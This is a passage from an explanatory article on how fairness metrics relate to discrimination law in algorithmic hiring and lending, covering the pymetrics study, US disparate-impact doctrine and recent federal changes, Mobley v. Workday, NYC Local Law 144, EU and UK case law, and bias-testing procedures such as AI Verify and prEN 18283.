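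Grouping positions by occupation hid almost all of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Without the correction for multiple tests, 136 positions would have counted as having adverse impact against Black applicants, instead of 82. The researchers say the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

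About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers think they undercounted the affected people and positions. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't.

### What the hiring study doesn't measure

The study examined which applicants the models selected, but the researchers had no information on how good the applicants were or how well they would have done the job, so they couldn't calculate true positive rates or predictive values. Their results show that independence failed by a wide margin in many positions, but not whether the models wrongly rejected qualified people more often in one group than in another. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that met the same business need, or what employers finally decided.

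HR Dive's report on the study includes no response from pymetrics, which another company acquired in 2022. The vendor had said earlier that it actively removed bias from each model. Outside researchers it funded examined seven models and found that pymetrics did constrain them during training to avoid adverse impact. This doesn't necessarily contradict the new findings, because a model that treats groups equally in its training data may not do so among the people who apply.

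Bana told HR Dive that the earlier audits had led her to expect the algorithms to be an example of best practice. She advises employers to check whom their software rejects for each position, and ideally to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage to see how they do. This sample would provide some of the missing information about whether the software's decisions are correct.

### Rejection by every employer

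Testing each job separately can also miss people who are rejected by every employer they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. As a rough comparison, if each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, that figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them, though only about 500 people in the data made exactly ten applications.

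The main reason is probably that the models used much of the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. In some cases, different employers used the same model, so a second application was unlikely to change the outcome.

To see whether these people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was unsuitable for every position. But in a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

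The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that relying on one vendor may explain the difference. But the earlier experiment's applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants vary in ability, so even employers who use completely separate methods would tend to reject some of the same people. Without data on job performance, nobody can tell how much of the repeated rejection came from the shared software and how much from real differences between applicants.

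## What discrimination law asks a test to show

Companies often want a fairness metric to show that their model is lawful. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Discrimination law forbids a certain disparity between groups.
2. The metric measures that disparity.
3. The model passes the metric.
4. The model therefore complies with the law.

A disparity between groups is rarely unlawful in itself. An organisation may keep a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if it can justify the rule. Direct discrimination doesn't depend on group figures. A lender that refuses a good applicant because of her religion breaks the law even if it approves people of every religion at the same rate.

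It's also hard to know in advance which disparity to measure, because the court decides which groups to compare, among which applicants and at which stage of the decision. If someone complains about approval rates, showing that true positive rates are equal doesn't address the complaint. A model may also pass only because the test included too few people to detect a gap, or used labels that obscured one.

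The law forbids more than one thing, so the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. For example, employers in many countries must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and comparing selection rates can't show whether they did.

A fairness metric is evidence on only some of the points that the two sides in a discrimination case have to prove, so failing one does not prove discrimination. Those points also differ between legal systems.

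### The American sequence of proof

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required its workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well. The US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even without intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a claim.

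| What has to be proved | By whom | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A particular practice causes a disparate impact** | Claimant | Selection rates, impact ratio, significance test |
| **The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity** | Employer | Evidence that the score predicts job performance, overall and in each group |
| **The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact** | Claimant | The same figures for a second model |

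To show a disparate impact, a claimant usually compares selection rates, but the figures must concern a particular practice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court said that this wasn't enough, because many things besides the employer's hiring practices could explain the difference. A tester should therefore compare the people the model assessed with the people it selected.

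A fair overall result doesn't excuse an unfair stage in a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this made up for the difference in pass rates. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Black candidates who failed the test had still lost their chance at promotion.

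To show business necessity, the employer needs evidence that the score predicts how well people do the job, which the size of the gap doesn't provide. Sufficiency metrics help a little, but they are only as reliable as the label. If the label is a manager's appraisal, the employer has shown only that the score predicts appraisals.

The claimant has to compare two models to show that a better alternative exists. In the running example, these could be the lender's current model and one that also uses rent records.

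| | Current model | With rent records |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A approved** | 690 (60 default) | 685 (60 default) |
| **Group B approved** | 380 (60 default) | 405 (60 default) |
| **Loans repaid** | 950 | 970 |
| **Impact ratio** | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The second model has less impact on Group B and makes more good loans with no more defaults. Unless the rent records are expensive, a lender that refused to use them would have trouble defending its current model. The second model's impact ratio is still far below 0.8, but the law requires the lender only to avoid unnecessary disparity, not to eliminate all of it.

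The sequence also varies with the protected attribute. In age cases under federal employment law, the employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to show that no less harmful method was available.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement a low priority (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates the Constitution by pushing organisations to balance outcomes by race.

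Federal agencies then changed their own rules:

- **Federal funding.** In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The transport department did something similar in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports, and the education department followed in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's version.
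- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Chhun and colleagues add that the agency supervising national banks has also dropped the concept.
- **Employment.** The EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule would also deprive employers of official advice on business necessity. The National Law Review points out that these guidelines tell employers how to show that a selection method is job-related.

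The effect of these changes depends on the statute. Title VII contains the doctrine, so neither the president nor an agency can repeal it, and rejected job applicants can still sue. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also includes it.

The law is less certain for other consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the doctrine appeared as an "effects test" in a regulation first published in 1977, which relied on Congress's intent. The 2026 rule removed that wording, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

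The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would also make Title VII claims much harder to win. Under its reading, claimants must show that the practice, rather than some outside factor, caused the disparity. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related, and an employer need only show that they rationally serve a valid business purpose. Any alternative must work just as well for the employer, with cost taken into account. An employer with a plausible model could then win even if the disparity was very large.

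The department worries about pressure on employers because, it claims, almost every hiring method affects some group more than another. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court had enforced both kinds of discrimination claim for years without finding a constitutional conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also complained that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the opinion isn't binding, but employers can expect federal agencies to follow it.

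### State law

Federal agencies can't change state law. The executive order asked the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, said they would keep enforcing these laws. The State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* describes disparate-impact liability as constitutional and says that a disparity is unlawful only if it is unjustified. The guidance covers housing, lending, jobs, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing group. It creates no new duties and doesn't name a fairness metric.

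Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, their results and how the employer responded. Ignoring a gap in the results could therefore count against an employer, in addition to the gap itself.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The 2024 law, which HR Dive (2026) had expected to take effect at the end of June, would have required employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The new law has no such general duty and relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

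### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American case on AI hiring tools is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four other people over 40 joined him, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

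That order, from May 2025, let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Judge Rita Lin said the central issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, which shared evidence could settle for the whole group (MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025)). The claimants had to meet only a low standard at that stage (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)).

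In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In June she allowed claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that a software company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law.

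Lin also allowed a claim that the software can detect disability through proxies such as gaps in employment. The ruling was procedural because Workday had argued that the claim came too late, not that it was weak. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for a similar procedural reason. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Workday denies the claims, saying that its tools look only at qualifications and that its own tests confirm they don't harm protected groups (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026)). Leaving age and race out of the inputs helps answer an accusation of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact. The company's tests could be relevant to both, but the court would need to know which groups, jobs and metrics they covered.

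### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City prescribes a metric for testing automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

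If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor uses selection rates to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. These calculations don't require ground truth, so the audit can't show whether the tool chooses good workers or whether it wrongly rejects more of them from one group than from another.

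If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the sample's median score. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio compares these rates between groups.

Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can miss disparities in the employer's actual decisions. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 of whom are men. The selection rates are then 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

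The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. It doesn't cover age or disability, and a completed audit is no defence to a claim under other discrimination laws. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to their tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18.

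The law's strength is that auditors can calculate the same figures for every tool from data employers usually have. Outsiders can use these figures to raise questions about a tool, but they would need more information to answer most of them.

### How European law handles proof

In the EU, someone who complains of indirect discrimination must first present facts that suggest it. The organisation then has to prove that it didn't discriminate, or that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's equality directives cover rules that "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage, so statistics help but aren't always required.

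EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's highest court considered a British rule that gave workers protection from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court didn't think this gap was obviously large enough to be evidence of sex discrimination, but said a smaller gap could be if it persisted for a long time.

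Metrics that use ground truth become relevant when the organisation tries to justify its rule. A credit model that barely predicts repayment for one group is a poor means of avoiding defaults. Whether the model is necessary depends partly on whether a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. American claimants have to prove that such an alternative exists, but in Europe the organisation generally has to show that its rule is necessary. A European lender therefore has more reason to compare several models and keep the results.

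The rule against direct discrimination is stricter, because organisations usually can't justify breaking it. Direct discrimination can also happen through a proxy, such as the district where people live. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter, and the court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. It also held that the policy would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A model that leaves out ethnic origin may therefore still discriminate directly.

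Chhun and colleagues conclude that neither French nor EU law requires demographic parity in financial services, which is consistent with the *Test-Achats* judgment. An insurer or lender may treat people differently for objective reasons connected with the decision, such as income or debt. EU consumer credit law also treats a loan someone can't repay as a harm to the borrower, so a lender can't simply approve more people until approval rates match across groups.

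### What *Test-Achats* did and didn't require

EU law once let member states exempt insurers from the ban on sex discrimination if accurate statistics showed that sex affected the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court struck down that exemption, with effect from December 2012. Insurers could no longer use a customer's sex to set premiums or benefits, even though women had fewer car accidents on average. The resulting price changes shifted costs from some customers to others.

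The judgment didn't require men and women to pay the same on average. Suppose a car insurer charges €400 for a small engine and €600 for a large one, and 30% of its female customers and 60% of its male customers have large engines. Women then pay €460 on average and men €520. The insurer fails a test of equal average premiums, but its pricing can still be lawful, since the European Commission's guidance permits pricing by engine size.

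A flip test on the customer's sex would correctly show that sex doesn't affect the price. But the insurer would also pass that test if it based its prices on height, which the same guidance forbids as a stand-in for sex. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to ask why each input predicts the risk.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

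The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 10 mentions only data, but Chhun and colleagues argue that it must also concern a system's outputs. A provider, they reason, can't judge whether a bias could lead to discrimination without considering the resulting decisions. They describe the two provisions as a fairness requirement. *All is (Not) Fair in EU AI Law*, a paper by Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer, argues that the Act imposes no such requirement. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), Davis and Schwemer point out that the word "fairness"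 appears only in the Act's recitals and that lawmakers dropped a fairness principle the European Parliament had proposed.

The disagreement is mostly about the word "fairness". Under either reading, providers must examine and reduce bias, but they have no prescribed metric or maximum gap. Davis and Schwemer expect any more precise requirements to come from technical standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

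### The UK and Singapore

British law on indirect discrimination resembles EU law and sets no fixed threshold or metric. A claimant doesn't have to explain why a rule disadvantages a group. In *Essop* (2017), ethnic minority candidates for promotion at the Home Office passed a test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could still bring their claims, though the employer could then try to justify the test.

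Public bodies in Great Britain also have a duty to consider equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court reached this conclusion without finding that the software was biased.

Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act covers only direct discrimination. An employer isn't liable under the Act just because a neutral screening rule selects fewer women, so a flip test comes closer than an impact ratio to testing for what the Act prohibits. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published non-binding fairness principles for finance. Its Veritas project gives firms software and decision trees for choosing a metric, and asks them to document the trade-offs.

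### Do error rates preserve inequality?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in two 2021 papers that most fairness metrics fit EU law badly. They call a metric "bias-preserving" if a model can satisfy it by perfectly reproducing the outcomes in its data. Equal error rates are an example, because a lending model that predicts every repayment correctly makes no errors in either group, even if the groups repay at different rates for unjust reasons.

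Wachter and colleagues believe EU law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing disadvantages as well as treating people consistently. So they think anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric should have to justify treating the existing situation as a neutral starting point. They don't claim such metrics are unlawful in themselves.

As a standard first piece of evidence, they propose conditional demographic disparity. The tester divides people by a factor that may legitimately affect the decision, such as income, and makes this calculation for each band:

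disparity = group's share of refusals − group's share of approvals

A positive result means that the group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved. The table divides the lender's 2,000 applicants into two income bands.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Group B's share of refusals | Group B's share of approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher income** | 600 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 38% | 29% | 9 points |
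| **Lower income** | 90 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 73% | 61% | 12 points |
| **Everyone** | 690 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 67% | 36% | 31 points |

The disparity is much smaller within each income band, so income accounts for a large part of the overall figure, and the lender would have to explain the rest. Wachter and colleagues say that comparing people within bands resembles how the EU's highest court has compared groups in past cases. They think judges, not software, have to decide from the context whether the remaining gap is illegal.

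As with conditional demographic parity, the choice of condition can hide a disparity. If the groups' incomes differ because of past discrimination, this metric can preserve inequality too.

The result also depends on group size. If Group B had only 100 applicants and the approval rates stayed at 69% and 38%, the overall disparity would fall from 31 points to 11. A tester should report the approval rates in each band as well.

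Critics also question the legal argument. For private companies, EU equality law is mostly a ban on discrimination. It permits measures to compensate for past disadvantage but doesn't generally require them. Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues argued in 2023 that EU law can't be used as a decision tree for choosing a metric, because courts weigh the facts of each case. Error rates may also matter when an organisation has to justify its model, since a model that wrongly refuses more good applicants from one group is harder to defend as appropriate.

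Wachter and colleagues argue persuasively that equal error rates can't rule out indirect discrimination. Their argument is a good reason to report conditional approval rates in Europe, but not a reason to stop reporting error rates.

### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

If a lender corrects a gap in true positive rates by using a lower threshold for Group B, it will refuse some Group A applicants whose scores would have been high enough in Group B. Those applicants could claim direct discrimination, because their group determined the outcome.

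Since 1991, Title VII, the US employment discrimination law, has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. People in majority groups have the same protection as anyone else, and in *Ames* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that some lower courts had placed on them.

An employer can also break the law by throwing out a test's results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The city said it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case, and the gap in results was not enough evidence by itself.

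The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and says that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This view is hard to reconcile with Title VII, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective method with less disparate impact. Under *Ricci*, employers may also consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Employers are therefore safer looking for a better model before they use one than changing people's results afterwards.

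European law creates a similar problem. An insurer that wanted men and women to pay the same average premium couldn't take €60 off every man's bill, because that would be using sex to set prices. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the courts have kept it narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's highest court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. A threshold that automatically favours one group looks even harder to defend, because it can favour people with lower scores. The rules on age are more flexible, so a lender might be able to justify treating age groups differently.

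Organisations can also narrow a gap while applying the same rule to every applicant. They can collect better data about the group that the model serves badly, correct the labels, remove inputs that widen the gap without improving predictions, or change the threshold for everyone.

The law is less settled when a developer uses group data only during training, for example by penalising the model for unequal error rates. The finished model doesn't use anyone's group as an input, but the developer chose its rules partly for their effect on groups. Pauline Kim, an American law professor, argued in 2022 that taking race into account in this way isn't always disparate treatment, because no applicant's result depends on their own race. Under the Justice Department's view, the developer's purpose alone could make the practice unlawful.

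## Choosing a metric and recording the reasons

A tester who has settled the attributes, the labels and the size of gap that matters may still have several metrics to choose from, and each would lead the lender in the running example to a different conclusion. An organisation needs a procedure for choosing one and a record that lets somebody else check the choice later. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, the ACPR's discussion paper and a draft European standard each set out a procedure.

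### The AI Verify test and its decision tree

AI Verify combines technical tests, which software runs on the model, with process checks, which the company answers about itself. For the fairness test of a classification model, the company supplies four things, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests*:

- the model
- a test dataset
- the name of the column that holds the ground truth
- a list of sensitive features, such as gender and marital status

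If the company lists both sex and marital status, the software can compare combined groups, such as married women and married men. The software treats the ground-truth column as correct, so the company has to check the labels beforehand.

The company then uses a fairness decision tree to pick the metrics for its report. AI Verify includes a tree of its own, and its checklist also suggests the one from Aequitas, a free toolkit that researchers at the University of Chicago published in 2018. The Aequitas tree first asks whether the user cares more about whom the model selects or about whom its errors harm. For errors, it asks whether the model's output punishes people or helps them. The main branches are:

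| Concern | People the user most wants to protect | Metric to compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Each group as a whole | Number selected, or selection rate |
| **Errors in a punitive output** | Everyone the model flags | False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) |
| **Errors in a punitive output** | People who should not be flagged | False positive rate |
| **Errors in a helpful output** | Everyone the model turns down | False omission rate (share of refusals that are wrong) |
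| **Errors in a helpful output** | People who qualify for help | False negative rate |

A loan helps the applicant, so a lender worried about refusing good applicants would compare false negative rates, which are 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B. A risk analyst might treat refusal as the positive output and regard it as a punishment. The tree would then lead to the false positive rate, but a false positive is now a good applicant whom the lender refused, so the figures are again 10% and 20%. The tree therefore prevents some confusion about which outcome is "positive". Users still have to decide whom to protect, and two managers at the same bank might decide differently.

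### What the sample report leaves to the company

AI Verify Foundation's 2023 sample report shows the result of this process for an invented company with a mock credit model. The company chose to compare men and women by false discovery rate and negative predictive value. The gap in false discovery rates was 0.04 for one of the model's two output classes and 0.01 for the other. If the model had put 500 men and 500 women in the first class, a gap of 0.04 would mean 20 more wrong predictions for one gender than for the other.

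The report describes a gap close to zero as ideal but sets no limit on how large it can be. If the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable, the report recommends no further action. Otherwise, it suggests reviewing the data and the model, or correcting the model with a bias-reduction method.

A reader would struggle to judge whether 0.04 is acceptable, because the results page gives no group sizes or confidence intervals. The company tested only gender, although race and age are among the model's inputs. Elsewhere, the report lists the model's accuracy as 50%, so its predictions could be about equally reliable for men and women and still be poor for both.

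The process checks are supposed to supply the reasons for choosing a metric, and ten of them concern fairness. For one, the company provides documentary evidence of a strategy for selecting metrics that suit the system's purpose. For another, it defines sensitive features consistent with legislation and its own values, and identifies which groups are privileged. Others cover consulting the people affected and monitoring the metrics after launch.

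The invented company answered yes to four of the ten checks, no to three and "not applicable" to three. It marked the strategy for selecting metrics "not applicable", even though it had selected two metrics. The example isn't evidence of how real companies behave, but it shows that a company can complete a report without explaining its choice. A yes means only that a document exists, and the reasons in it could be bad.

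According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the current toolkit has 85 criteria in 11 checklists, the same totals as in the sample report. It has separate fairness tests for classification and regression, along with an assessment based on Veritas, Singapore's project for financial firms. The eight fairness metrics listed for the 2.0 tests all compare error rates or predictive values. The list omits the measures of selection mentioned in the 2023 checklist, so a company that wants an impact ratio may have to calculate it separately.

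Under the current instructions, the user runs the test first and selects the fairness tree while preparing the report. A company could therefore see all the results before choosing a metric. To make its choice credible, it should record the metric and the acceptable gap, with a date, before it runs the software.

### The ACPR's three questions

Chhun and colleagues suggest that financial firms choose a metric by answering three questions in order. They expect the answers to depend on the firm's general policy as well as on the model.

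**Does a rule require demographic parity?** For a French lender, they find no such rule, so the lender doesn't have to equalise approval rates.

**Do the groups differ in risk?** In the lending example, 70% of Group A and 40% of Group B would repay. Chhun and colleagues consider independence suitable only when risks are fairly similar, so this gap rules it out as the lender's main metric. The choice between separation and sufficiency is harder. A large difference in base rates favours separation, because sufficiency can make the lender stricter with the disadvantaged group. But a large difference in the applicants' circumstances, such as their incomes, often favours sufficiency, because a score then means the same for everyone.

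Groups with very different repayment rates will usually differ in both ways, so the lender needs to ask why. Chhun and colleagues lean towards sufficiency if the differences reflect risks the lender legitimately wants to consider, and towards separation if they mainly reflect past injustice. This overstates what separation can do, because separation is a bias-preserving metric and can still pass on the effects of past injustice.

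**Which error matters more?** A lender that most wants to avoid loans people can't repay would choose sufficiency and compare positive predictive values. One that most wants to avoid refusing people who would repay would choose separation and compare true positive rates. (The paper's own loan example names sufficiency for both aims, apparently by mistake.)

The answer to the third question can determine whether the lender becomes stricter or more lenient with Group B, which has the lower positive predictive value and the lower true positive rate. To raise Group B's positive predictive value from 84% to 91%, the lender could become stricter and approve, for example, 300 good applicants and 30 bad ones instead of 320 and 60. But the group's true positive rate would then fall from 80% to 75%. A lender that chose true positive rate as its metric would instead try to approve more good applicants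 from Group B.

### A model justification

Suppose the lender's policy is to serve everyone who would repay. Its record could read as follows:

> The model decides applications for personal loans. The lender compares Groups A and B because discrimination law protects the attribute that distinguishes them. No rule requires equal approval rates, and the groups' repayment rates differ widely (70% and 40%). The lender's policy is to serve everyone who would repay, so it compares true positive rates. Before testing, its risk committee allowed a gap of five percentage points. The measured gap is 10 points (90% and 80%), so the model fails. The figures for refused applicants are estimates from a random sample of approvals. Approval rates (69% and 38%) and positive predictive values (91% and 84%) also differ. The lender will not launch the model until a version meets the limit.

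The sentence about policy matters most because it gives a reason that a critic can dispute. "The lender uses true positive rates because they are an industry standard" would give the critic nothing to argue with. The record also includes two unflattering results from metrics the lender didn't choose, so a reader can see what the chosen metric doesn't show.

The full file should explain why the limit is five points. With 400 good applicants in Group B, a five-point gap means the lender turns away 20 people it would have approved at Group A's rate. The measured gap of 10 points means it turns away 40. A committee can discuss whether it is willing to turn away 20 such people more easily than it can discuss an abstract percentage.

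Chhun and colleagues also want the lender to record what it did about the bias and whether the correction created new problems. For instance, reducing a gap between men and women can widen one between age groups. They want people outside the development team to validate the results, and they want the lender to keep measuring bias after launch because its customers and data will change.

### The draft European standard

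The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine and reduce certain biases but doesn't specify how. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. One result is prEN 18283, a draft on managing bias, which CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes as a harmonised standard. If the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

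The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes its main steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify it.
3. Fix the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable error, before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing the real-world outcomes is only a recommendation.
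5. Record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

For the lender, part of a bias profile might look like this, with invented tolerances:

| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing people who would repay** | Gap in true positive rates | 5 points | 10 points, to Group B's disadvantage |
| **Lending to people who can't repay** | Gap in false positive rates | 5 points | 10 points, to Group A's disadvantage |
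| **Reacting to the recorded group** | Flip test | No changed decisions | None changed |

Using a separate metric for each risk is better than picking one for the whole model, because it shows that the lender's mistakes harm both groups in different ways. The metrics still conflict, as the draft acknowledges.

The tests in the draft also require a provider to show that its system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is, which can change the result. The version of the lender's model that uses rent records approves 625 of the 700 good applicants in Group A and 345 of the 400 in Group B, a gap of three points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about one point in Group B's favour to seven points against it. A conventional test would find no significant difference, and the measured gap is within the five-point limit. But the true gap could plausibly be seven points, so the lender would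 fail if it had to show that the gap was below five. To pass with the same approval rates, it would need more than four times as many applicants.

That is a demanding standard for small groups, and Article 21 lists many of them. A provider may have too few people with a given religion or disability in its data to demonstrate anything. If authorities insisted on proof for every group, many useful systems could never pass. The draft would do more good if it required providers to state which groups they couldn't test and explain how they would get the data.

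The main differences between the three procedures concern timing and who sees the reasons.

| | AI Verify | ACPR paper | prEN 18283 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary toolkit | Discussion paper | Draft standard supporting the AI Act |
| **Choice of metric** | Decision tree | Three questions | A justified metric for each risk |
| **When the company sets the acceptable gap** | Any time | After choosing the metric | Before testing |
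| **Who sees the reasons** | The company and anyone it shows | Management, validators and auditors | The company and the authorities |

### Who gets to check the choice

Napolitano objects that the people a system affects won't see its bias profile. They have some rights to an explanation of a decision, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how much bias it tolerates. Most providers of systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before launch.

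Her main example is Facebook's delivery of job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness found that women made up 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers in France and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the system discriminatory in 2025. Meta had argued that its algorithm reaches the people most interested in an advert, and it rejected the French decision. The case became known because outsiders investigated, which is much harder to do with software that screens CVs inside a company.

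A second criticism concerns who writes the standard. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, doubt that technical bodies have the legitimacy to settle moral questions that lawmakers left open. They also warn that a standard for every kind of AI system may be too vague to help, while a precise one may not suit all the systems it covers. According to its official abstract, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers, among other things, bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This adds to the worry because it gives companies a part in deciding what counts as bias.

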